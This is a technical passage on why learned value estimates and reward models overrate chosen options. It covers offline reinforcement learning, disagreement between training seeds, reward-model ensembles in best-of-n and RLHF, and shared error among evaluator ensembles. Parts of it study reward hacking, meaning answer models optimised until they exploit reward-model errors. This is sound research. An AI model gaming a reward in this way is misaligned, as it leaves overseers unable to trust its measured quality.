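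Fujimoto and colleagues ran their main experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for actions such as motor forces that can take any value in a range. Because DDPG cannot compare infinitely many actions, it trains a second network, the actor, to output the action with the highest estimated value. One DDPG agent controlled the robot and produced the data. Another, with new random weights, learned from these data without controlling the robot during training. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and compared the second agent's estimated values with the returns its policy earned when they ran it from recorded situations.

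| Dataset | How the first agent produced it | What happened to the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | one million steps from its whole training, with strong random noise in its actions | performed worse than the first agent; its values were highly unstable |
| Concurrent | one million steps with mild noise, while both agents trained on the same growing record | performed much worse in every trial; its values diverged |
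| Imitation | one million steps after it had finished training | failed to learn; its values diverged rapidly |

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records. The first agent's values remained stable. When it overrated an action, it tried that action and added the result, which was lower than predicted, to the data. The second agent started with different weights, so it overrated different actions, which the first agent had no reason to try.

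An expert rarely makes mistakes, so its records contain little that would lower the estimates for bad actions. This may help explain why they led to rapid divergence. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. Action B earns 1 in the first state and leads to the second, where action A earns nothing and leads back. The best policy alternates between B and A, and the data contain only these two moves. A simple method that estimates an action's value in one state from its records in the other gives B the value 1/(1 − γ²) and A the value γ/(1 − γ²) in both states. Each value is correct in the state where the data contain that action. But B has the higher value in both states, so the agent always chooses B instead of alternating.

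Gulcehre and colleagues tested the role of coverage in a task from DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game environments. They compared data from an expert with data from a noisy expert that made a quarter of its decisions at random. Agents that copied the recorded actions did worse with the noisy data, whereas value-based methods did as well or better. The random decisions lowered the quality of the recorded play but included more of the actions an agent might try.

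Further experiments support the view that distance from the data causes the failures. In Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, a network learns to propose actions typical of the records. The agent adjusts these actions slightly and takes the one with the highest value. BCQ matched or outperformed the agent that collected the data in every task. Allowing larger adjustments on the expert's data worsened BCQ's performance and made its values less stable. Ordinary DDPG learned from only 5,000 random steps in two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, because both were small enough for random actions to cover well.

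Restricting the maximum to recorded actions also fixes the three-state example. The values of continuing become 0.9 and 0.81, and the agent stops in state 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table, this restriction produces a policy that does at least as well as the logging policy when starting from any recorded state. The proof assumes that actions have no random effects and that the data consist of unbroken sequences.

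### Why a second estimator does not supply missing data

Double estimators cannot solve the problem, because neither set of estimates is based on data about the missing action. If A values the shortcut at 5 and B values it at 4, the target for continuing in state 2 falls from 4.5 to 3.6, still well above the correct value of 0.9. Van Hasselt's argument depends on B being right on average, as an average of real outcomes would be, but nothing ensures this when B has no outcomes to average. The proof that double Q-learning finds the best policy likewise requires every action to be tried infinitely often in every state.

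Gulcehre and colleagues trained Double DQN, a neural-network version of the double estimator, on fixed records of Atari games. It severely overestimated its returns, and the error grew as they reduced the data. They take this as a sign that the error comes mainly from extrapolation, which the double estimator was not designed to correct. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because noise also increases with less data. Double DQN's second estimator is also an older copy of the first, so their errors are not independent.

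Their alternative shows more clearly that the harm comes from repeated maximisation. In the training target, it replaces the highest estimate with the estimate for the action that the logging policy took next. The model then learns the value of the logging policy, and the agent maximises only once, when it starts to act. This greatly reduced overestimation on datasets of every size. It scored about as well as Double DQN with the full data and considerably better with small subsets. A single maximisation can still select an overrated action, but the error does not feed back into training.

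### States at the edge of a simulator's reach

Another approach trains a simulator on the fixed data and lets the agent practise there, where it can try the shortcut and see the predicted result. Since small mistakes accumulate over a long simulation, researchers usually start from a recorded state and simulate only a few steps. They also subtract a penalty from the reward where the simulator's predictions seem uncertain. This design assumes that the simulator's mistakes are the only remaining problem, so a perfect simulator would need no penalty.

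In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the learned simulator with the true environment. They used datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark in which a score of 100 is roughly expert performance. The average score over nine datasets dropped from 97 to 39 for MOBILE, the leading method of this type in their comparison. The uncertainty penalty is zero in an exact simulator, so every method that relies only on such a penalty would have failed in the same way.

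This happens because some states can appear only at the last step of a simulation. In the three-state example, if every simulation starts in state 1 and lasts two steps, it always ends on reaching state 3. State 3 therefore appears in the records as a next state, but never as a state in which the agent acts. Its values enter the target for state 2, but no update corrects them. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. At γ = 0.99, an error in their values keeps 96 per cent of its size after passing back four steps.

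Sims and colleagues confirmed this explanation in a simple two-dimensional environment. They gave the agent the exact environment but limited simulations to 10 steps, whereas a full episode had 30. Its performance improved, then collapsed as it learned to head for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Inserting the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone solved the problem, although these were only 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

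The benchmark results are also evidence against simulator error as the main cause. Without penalties, estimated values on a dataset for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, rose above 10 billion. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, values that large would require simulated rewards of around 100 million per step, but the simulated rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards.

The proposed remedy, RAVL, trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. In the simple environment, the networks' estimates differed much more for edge-of-reach states than for other states, so taking the minimum lowered the values of edge-of-reach states most. The D4RL datasets below come from partly trained agents ("medium"), the training history of such agents ("mixed"), or both partly trained and expert agents ("medium-expert").

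| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, exact simulator | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
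| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

RAVL averages 94 with the learned simulator and 96 with the exact one, so it does not depend on the simulator's mistakes. However, Sims and colleagues retuned one of RAVL's settings for the exact simulator, while the corresponding setting in MOBILE no longer had any effect. MOBILE's collapse also varied by dataset. It lost almost all of its score on Walker2d but hardly changed on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets.

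Sims and colleagues suggest that the older methods worked with learned simulators because simulators also tend to be uncertain far from the recorded states, so the methods' penalties happened to discourage the agent from visiting edge-of-reach states. In three datasets, the correlation between such a penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks ranged from 0.27 to 0.49, which supports this explanation only moderately. Sims and colleagues also note that learned simulators are already very accurate on these benchmarks. Where simulators are less accurate, their errors may matter as much as edge-of-reach states, and an agent may need protection against both.

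### Recent work

Researchers still treat bootstrapped overestimates as a central difficulty. *SMAC* (2026) calls errors in value estimates the main problem for methods that learn from fixed data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) both warn that errors for actions with little data can spread through the training targets. These descriptions don't show how large the errors are in current systems. Most methods now include some protection, so the runaway values of an unprotected agent from 2019 are a poor guide to how accurate these methods are.

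According to *SMAC*, most methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, restrict which actions may enter the target, or lower the values of unfamiliar actions, as conservative Q-learning does. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes choosing actions with lower uncertainty for the targets. But avoiding every unrecorded action may be too strict. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 method by Mao and colleagues that mixes recorded actions with slightly different ones in its targets, and reports that such extrapolation can improve results if the method controls it.

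## What does disagreement between training seeds reveal about the chosen option?

When Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents on the same growing dataset, the agents overrated different actions because they had started from different random weights. Developers can use this effect to find predictions with little support in the data, without collecting more. They train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the runs' predictions for the option that one run chose.

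### One dataset, many functions

The networks that Fahlberg and colleagues trained on GB1 variants made similar predictions near the training data and diverged farther away. Many functions fit the training data about equally well, and the seed determines which one a run learns. A function that differs from the others where data are plentiful fits worse, but differing where data are sparse has little or no effect on the fit.

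In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This becomes a problem when these models behave differently in use. Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects others at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case numbers are enough to estimate this difference, but not to estimate β and D separately.

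For instance, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. But at the peak, 3 per cent of the population is infectious in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated noise-free data from the epidemic model itself, so the fitted model had the right form. The forecast still depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

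They trace such failures to a lack of positivity (also called overlap). The data don't include the cases that would tell the candidate functions apart. They contrast this with failures that the data cause, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improve predictions on held-out images, so every run would probably learn to use them, and comparing seeds would not expose the fault.

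### Four measurements

Suppose five training runs predict the recovery rates for two treatments. Doctors gave 99 per cent of patients the covered treatment, which has a true recovery rate of 0.60, and 1 per cent the sparse treatment, which has a true recovery rate of 0.40.

| Run | Prediction, covered | Prediction, sparse | Choice | Other runs' average for that choice | Held-out error | True rate of the choice |
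|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.95 | sparse | 0.46 | 0.243 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | covered | 0.61 | 0.240 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.55 | covered | 0.61 | 0.241 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | sparse | 0.51 | 0.241 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | covered | 0.61 | 0.240 | 0.60 |

The held-out error is the expected squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting recovery as 1 and anything else as 0. Noise that no model can remove accounts for 0.240 of it. The runs' errors differ by only 0.003, so a developer who compared them on held-out patients would think the runs interchangeable, yet their predictions for the sparse treatment range from 0.20 to 0.95.

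The standard deviation of predictions across training runs is 0.30 for the treatment with sparse data and 0.008 for the well-covered one, a ratio of 36. Comparing the spread with that of a well-covered option provides a baseline, which is especially useful for reward models because their scores have no natural unit.

Two of the five runs pick the sparse treatment, and only four of the ten pairs of runs make the same choice. How often runs agree depends on how close the options' predicted values are, as well as on their spread across runs. If every prediction for the sparse treatment were halved, its spread would still be 18 times that of the covered treatment, but all five runs would choose the covered one. Runs may also split between two equally good options, in which case the disagreement does no harm.

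**Cross-scoring.** The other runs score the option that one run chose. Run 1 predicts a recovery rate of 0.95 for its choice, but the other four give it an average of only 0.46. Over all five runs, the average prediction for the chosen option falls from 0.71 to 0.56. In symbols, with â_s as the choice of run s, the drop is the average over s of

Q_s(x, â_s) − average over t ≠ s of Q_t(x, â_s).

Each run's prediction is Q_s = Q\* + B + e_s, where Q\* is the true value, B is the error shared by all runs, and e_s is the error that depends on the seed and averages zero over seeds. The seed variance is the variance of e_s. Run s tends to choose an option where its own e_s is high, but the other runs' seeds didn't influence that choice, so their seed errors there still average zero. The expected drop from run s's score to the other runs' scores is therefore the average of e_s at the chosen option,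 which is the seed's contribution to the optimizer's curse. Van Hasselt's double estimator relies on the same independence. The shared error B is in every score, so it cancels out of the drop and remains after cross-scoring. Run 1's choice still scores 0.46 after cross-scoring, although its true value is 0.40.

**Realised results.** If the clinic adopted each rule in turn, the recovery rates would be 0.40, 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Only this measurement, of the four, needs new outcomes from a trial or a simulator. It also shows whether disagreement between the rules affects recovery. If the sparse treatment worked as well as the covered one, all five rules would have the same recovery rate even where their choices differed.

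The two votes partly reflect how the developers draw the initial weights, so they don't mean that the sparse treatment has a 40 per cent chance of being better. In the epidemic example, D'Amour and colleagues changed the distribution of starting values and got a different distribution of forecasts from the same data. They regard retraining as a conservative test because it samples only some of the functions that fit the data. A large spread is good evidence that the data don't determine a prediction, but a small spread is much weaker evidence that they do.

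### Language and image classifiers

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of it and the order of the training examples.

On held-out examples, the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a test set designed to catch models that rely on superficial clues, such as whether the two sentences share the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. On sentence pairs of this type, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to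 66.2 per cent.

Accuracy was reasonably consistent across runs in five of the test set's six main categories, so unfamiliar inputs don't always make runs disagree. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that handled word order relatively well and those that ignored it lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. This fits McCoy and colleagues' explanation that training can end up in many equally attractive places.

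D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences between image classifiers. They trained 50 networks of a standard type, ResNet-50, on the photograph collection ImageNet with different seeds, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times. To test the networks on unfamiliar inputs, they used ObjectNet, which shows some of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50, average accuracy | ResNet-50, pairs disagree on | BiT, average accuracy | BiT, pairs disagree on |
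|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all classes | 76% | 16% | 86% | 6% |
| ImageNet, classes also in ObjectNet | not reported | 25% | not reported | 9% |
| ObjectNet | 26% | 51% | 52% | 25% |

Part of this increase reflects the difficulty of ObjectNet, because networks that are often wrong can be wrong in different ways. The table also shows that similar accuracy can hide disagreement. Two ResNet-50 networks typically disagree on half of the ObjectNet images, yet the standard deviation of accuracy across networks is only 0.2 percentage points. On heavily pixelated ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation is 2.4 points, compared with 0.1 for the originals. Accuracy on the originals also did not clearly predict which networks would be most accurate under pixelation and other distortions.

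A theoretical result in the same paper helps explain why searching for high predictions makes such differences worse. D'Amour and colleagues analysed simple networks with random features, in which training adjusts only the last layer. Two networks with independent random features have practically the same error on familiar inputs, but there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples the error of one and hardly affects the other. A search guided by one model can therefore find errors that only that model makes.

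### Reward models

Best-of-n is such a search, guided by a single reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much its result depends on the seed. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and summarising news articles faithfully.

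The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points depending on the task and model size. They differed much more under best-of-n. The table gives the results for the largest models on Reddit summaries, where "same" and "different" refer to the pretraining seed.

| n | Pick the same answer: same | Pick the same answer: different | Score of the winner: own model | Score of the winner: same | Score of the winner: different |
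|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Two models with different pretraining seeds usually disagree about which of 16 answers is best. They choose the same answer on 39 to 45 per cent of prompts, compared with 55 to 70 per cent for models with the same pretraining seed and 6 per cent for models choosing at random. The ranges cover the three model sizes and the two tasks with preference data, Reddit summaries and helpful answers.

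When a reward model chooses the best of n = 64 answers, it scores the winner 2.21 above an average answer. Models from other pretraining seeds score the same winner only 1.68 above average, which is 76 per cent of the apparent gain. This percentage is almost the same for every n from 2 to 64, as would be expected if the scores of two such models had similar spreads and a constant correlation of about 0.76. This suggests that drawing more answers increases the overestimate through stronger selection, rather than by reaching answers on which the models disagree unusually often. For the other sizes and the helpfulness task, the gain measured by models from other pretraining seeds is between 74 and 81 per cent of the apparent gain at the largest n.

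At n = 64, the drop is 0.25 when only the fine-tuning seed changes, compared with 0.53 when the pretraining seed changes too. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share much of what it learned, including its mistakes. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected in 2022 that this made their own groups of reward models too alike to be useful. The pretraining seed in this experiment also determined which part of a large text collection each model was trained on, so the larger drop reflects different pretraining data as well as different initial weights.

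Eisenstein and colleagues also used the reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the answering model to produce answers with high reward. A penalty with weight λ discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when λ was small, and reward models from different pretraining seeds agreed least. RLHF moves much further from the original answers than best-of-n does, which may explain why disagreement grew during RLHF but not with a larger n.

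A larger reward model scored the final summaries to estimate their quality. The next table shows its average scores after RLHF with a single reward model.

| Penalty weight λ | 3 billion parameters | 770 million | 220 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.97 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | −0.40 |
| 0.03 | 1.59 | 1.51 | −0.46 |
| 0.01 | 1.73 | 1.43 | −1.78 |

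A weaker penalty allows the answering model to be optimised more strongly for reward. With the smallest reward model, weakening the penalty improved the summaries only down to λ = 0.1, and below that they became much worse. The largest reward model showed no such decline on this task. These scores are only a substitute for real outcomes, because the larger model used for scoring was trained on the same preference data and may share the smaller models' errors. Comparisons by PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen these data, showed more cases in which stronger optimisation reduced quality.

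### Newer models

Few groups have repeated this design on newer models. Pretraining five models costs far more than fine-tuning them. Comparing seeds also requires more than one model, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that organisations typically train only one reward model per domain.

The closest recent counterpart is *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which trained ten reward models on the same preference data. All ten used the same frozen language model, Gemma-2B-IT, so the comparison leaves out differences between pretraining runs, which mattered most in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues. On four sets of prompts from a standard benchmark, the ten models' scores for the same answer had a variance of 3 to 14, or a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.7.

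Some of this spread may be harmless, because a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons learns only differences between scores. If it adds 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt, all the comparisons and the best-of-n choice stay the same. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training objective that keeps the average score of each pair close to zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* also examines how much the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers varies across models. Anyone who measures the spread of reward model predictions needs a step like these, because harmless shifts will otherwise look like uncertainty.

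*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) offers some evidence that disagreement between seeds indicates poorly learned material. It tested whether language models trained with three seeds assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Most results were stable, but the few grammatical patterns on which the seeds disagreed more also tended to have lower accuracy, around 75 per cent in two examples, where guessing gives 50. With only three seeds, it is difficult to tell which patterns are really unstable.

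The actual results of current systems can also depend strongly on the seed. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares ways to teach a model when to answer and when to decline. On the question set TriviaQA, the difference in score between two of its reinforcement learning policies was +0.051 with one seed, 0.000 with another and −0.020 with a third. A developer who trained only once could have concluded that the first policy was better than the second, equal to it or worse. But the advantage of the paper's answer selector over the original filter stayed between +0.016 and +0.020 with all three seeds.

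Choosing the training configuration with the highest score also applies the argmax rule. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several combinations of reward functions for training a model on mathematical word problems. With the default seed, the best combination scored 0.795 and a close competitor 0.789. Retraining the winner with two other seeds gave 0.789 and 0.771, which average 0.780. The narrow lead may well have been luck, and the paper accordingly calls this comparison exploratory. All three runs scored well above the 0.738 of a smaller combination, so the variation between seeds does not put that difference in doubt.

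### Evaluation noise

A trained network normally gives the same prediction each time for the same input, so if all reward models score the same set of sampled answers, differences between runs in the first three measurements come from training. Realised results also depend on which patients the clinic happens to treat and how those patients do. If five identical rules with a true recovery rate of 0.60 were each used to treat 200 patients, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points.

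This noise adds to the seed variance, so one can estimate the seed variance by subtraction:

seed variance of the results ≈ observed variance − p(1 − p)/n,

where p is the recovery rate and n the number of patients per rule. An observed standard deviation of 5 points would leave about 3.6 points for the seeds. The formula assumes that each rule treats different patients. Testing all the rules on the same cases makes the comparison more precise but requires a different calculation.

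Two equally accurate models make different mistakes on the same test set, so one will score higher by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this effect by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test sentences. Differences in true accuracy between runs therefore made up about 7 per cent of the variance. For the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so these differences made up 86 per cent.

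Keeping the seed with the best validation score makes sense when validation scores predict test scores. The smaller model's top 15 per cent of runs by validation score were only 0.09 points above average on the test set, so their high validation scores were mostly luck, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Validation scores predicted test scores better for the larger model.

D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests for the same purpose. They compared the variation in accuracy between their networks with the variation expected if mistakes were distributed randomly among them. The variation on ImageNet was consistent with chance (p = 0.20). On ObjectNet it was much larger than chance would explain (p = 0.002), so some networks really were better than others on that dataset.

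A more complete approach separates several sources of variation at once. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two types of agent to find an object in small grid worlds, each with 30 seeds. He tested every agent on the same maps and repeated the tests three times. The result of seed s on map m in repetition r is then

y = μ + a_s + b_m + (ab)_sm + e_smr.

Here μ is the overall average, a_s is the general quality of the run, b_m is the ease of the map, and e_smr is evaluation noise. The term (ab)_sm is how much better or worse a run does on a particular map than we would expect from the run's general quality and the map's ease. For a decision rule, with situations in place of maps, (ab)_sm would show when a run does well overall but chooses badly for one rare type of patient, which an analysis of average results alone would miss.

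If one trains n_s runs and tests each on n_m fixed maps n_r times, the variance of the average result is

σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_seed×map/(n_s n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s n_m n_r).

Repeating the tests reduces only the last term, adding maps reduces the last two, and only more training runs reduce the first. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that about ten seeds per type of agent are enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in final success. Many researchers instead report a yes-or-no result for whether an agent has learned the task. Evaluation noise accounts for 76 per cent of the variance in that result, and detecting the same difference would take about a hundred seeds.

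Published "results across seeds" sometimes involve no retraining. *dFlowGRPO* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve image-generating models, reports results for three seeds, but the seeds change only the evaluation because repeated training would have taken too much computation. Its scores on one benchmark ranged from 0.925 to 0.929. This shows that the evaluation is precise, but another training run might still have given a different score.

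Even the same seed may not reproduce a run exactly. Computers round numbers at each step, so adding them in a different order can give slightly different results, and parallel hardware does not always keep the same order. *LODESTAR* (2026), which describes a method for choosing answers in question answering, repeated one training run with the same seed and data file, and the average score changed from 0.5343 to 0.5333. The standard deviation was 0.0054 across three seeds that changed the grouping and order of the training questions, so differences between same-seed runs explain little of the variation between seeds, although a single repetition gives only a rough estimate. Reveron-Fonseca, who trained small networks on one laptop processor, could reproduce a run's weights exactly.

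### The choice of records

In many programs, the seed controls both the random draws in training and the split of the records into training and held-out sets. Each run then trains on somewhat different records, so the spread in predictions across runs combines the effects of the random draws and the split. Averaging many runs reduces the effect of the random draws, but reducing the effect of the split requires more records.

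The clinic's model is an extreme case, because its seed variance is zero. Resampling can still measure how much its prediction for treatment C depends on the records. Each resample draws four patients at random from the four who received C, with repetition allowed, and the rate is recalculated. These rates would have a standard deviation of 0.22, close to the true standard error of 0.24, so resampling would clearly show that the prediction is uncertain.

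Developers can separate the two effects by varying the training seed while keeping the division of the records fixed, then varying the division while keeping the seed fixed. A crossed design, which pairs every seed with every division, also shows whether some seeds work better with particular divisions. The held-out records must stay the same throughout, or differences between test sets will also affect the comparison.

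The same reasoning applies to separate stages of training. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They measured how closely each model's associations between professions and gender followed employment statistics. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the models were almost equally good at rating sentence similarity. Their analysis implies that the pretraining seed accounted for about 30 per cent of the variance in these correlations and the fine-tuning seed for the rest. The 30 per cent is a rough estimate because there were only five pretrained models.

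### How many seeds are enough?

A standard deviation calculated from a few runs is itself uncertain. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, its relative error with S seeds is about

1/√(2(S − 1)).

With five seeds, this is 1/√8, or about 35 per cent. The true standard deviation may be well above or below the observed one.

| Seeds | Relative error | 95 per cent range for the true SD, as a multiple of the observed SD |
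|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.88 to 1.2 |

The observed 0.30 for the sparse treatment could come from a true value as low as 0.18, and the observed 0.008 for the covered treatment could come from one as high as 0.024. So five runs are enough to show that the sparse prediction is much less stable, but not whether one sparse option is half as stable as another.

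Some papers instead report the range from the lowest to the highest result. The range grows with the number of runs, averaging 1.7 standard deviations for three runs, 2.3 for five and 5.0 for a hundred. The 66-point range that McCoy and colleagues found among 100 copies would probably have been much smaller among five, so it isn't directly comparable with a range from three seeds.

Votes are even less precise than spreads. Two votes out of five for the sparse treatment are compatible with a true share anywhere between 5 and 85 per cent. If a sparse option wins in one run out of ten on average, there is a 59 per cent chance that it won't win in any of five runs. Averaging the predictions can still lead to the wrong choice. The five runs average 0.61 for the covered treatment and 0.56 for the sparse one, so the averaged model chooses correctly. But if 0.56 and 0.30 are the true mean and standard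 deviation across seeds, the average of five new runs would favour the sparse treatment about 36 per cent of the time.

When a rule searches through many options, five runs can agree closely on some of them by chance, even where the predictions are unstable. For about 2 per cent of sparse options, the observed spread will be less than a third of the true spread. This hardly matters for a clinic with three treatments, but among 1,000 sparse protein designs, about 20 would look far better supported than they are. A method that subtracts a penalty for disagreement would favour those designs.

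## When do all training runs agree on a wrong choice?

Training more runs guards against agreement by chance, but it doesn't help when every run makes the same mistake. In the example with five runs, the average prediction for the sparse treatment was 0.56, while its true recovery rate was 0.40. If a thousand further runs gave the same average, the difference of 0.16 would be shared error, and comparing the runs would not reveal it.

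### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem for groups of judges, meaning reward models or language models that grade answers. Suppose J models score the same options. The error of model j on an option is

e_j = c + u_j,

where c is the error that all the models share and u_j is the individual error of model j. These correspond to B and e_s in the comparison of seeds. Both vary from option to option with an average of zero, and c and all the u_j are independent of one another. An error that was the same for every option would not affect the choice.

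The average of the J scores has the error c + (u₁ + … + u_J)/J. Variances of independent quantities add up, and each u_j/J has a variance of Var(u)/J², so

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Averaging more models shrinks the individual part towards zero and leaves the shared part as it was.

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Every score contains the option's true value and c, so both cancel when one subtracts the mean. Only the distance between u_j and the average of the individual errors remains. That average has a variance of Var(u)/J, which reduces the expected squared distance from Var(u) to Var(u) − Var(u)/J. Therefore

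expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

This formula does not include the shared error. With five models, disagreement can be low when the average is unreliable and high when it is fairly accurate.

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared error | 1 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 1.008 |
| Only individual error | 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

A developer who treated the five scores in the first row as independent measurements would calculate a standard error of √(0.04/5), or 0.09. The error of the average has a standard deviation of 1.00, eleven times as large. Averaging a hundred models instead of five would reduce the error variance only from 1.008 to 1.0004.

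### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared part

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the models' scores alone can identify the shared error. Their proof uses any function h that assigns a number to each option and averages zero over the options. Each score is the sum of a true value and an error, so adding h to every option's true value and subtracting it from every model's error on that option leaves the scores unchanged. The shared error, however, changes from c to c − h.

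Suppose half of the candidate answers to a prompt are formatted as lists, and five reward models all score the lists 2 points higher than the other answers. The lists may really be 2 points better, or they may be no better and all five models overrate them by 2 points relative to the rest. The scores would be the same in both cases, even with five hundred models. To tell which explanation is right, a developer needs either evidence from outside the scores, such as results for some of the answers, or an assumption about the form of the shared error.

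### Searching more options

Shared error does more damage when the rule chooses among more options. Suppose a developer uses best-of-n with K answers and ranks them by their average score. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overestimate for the winner is at most

√(2v ln K),

where v is the error variance of the average score. (An error common to all K answers would be added to this.) The expected loss compared with the best of the K answers is at most twice as large, because both the winner's overestimate and the best answer's underestimate can contribute to it. For the mostly shared case above, the limits on the overestimate are as follows.

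| Number of answers K | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit with v = 1.008 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 2.90 | 3.34 |
| Limit if the individual error were the only error (v = 0.008) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Estimating v from disagreement would give the lower row. The limit has the same form as the earlier one for independent errors, and the actual overestimate may be much smaller. The result also covers searches that use earlier scores to propose new answers, but only if the errors still average zero and keep the same limited spread given all earlier answers and scores. This condition fails when a search learns to exploit an error.

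### Tests on real models

Afrin and Shihab measured how much error five reward models shared, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma-2B and one on Mistral-7B. Two small language models wrote the answers, and a reward model from a fourth family, based on Llama, stood in for true quality. An average of four of the models was only about as reliable as 1.5 independent models. When the highest-scoring of 32 answers was selected, replacing a single DeBERTa model with the average of four reduced the winner's overestimate by 33 per cent for one answering model and 46 per cent for the other, but the loss compared with the best available answer fell by only 10 and 16 per cent. The comparison changed both the number of models and which models were used, so the other models may have been better than the single one.

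The figure of 1.5 also depends on the stand-in for quality. If the stand-in overrates an answer, all the other models appear to underrate it, which looks the same as a shared error. Independent noise in the stand-in therefore makes the models seem more alike than they are. Afrin and Shihab show that two stand-ins with independent errors would remove this distortion, but such pairs are hard to find. In their tests, two held-out models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematical problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

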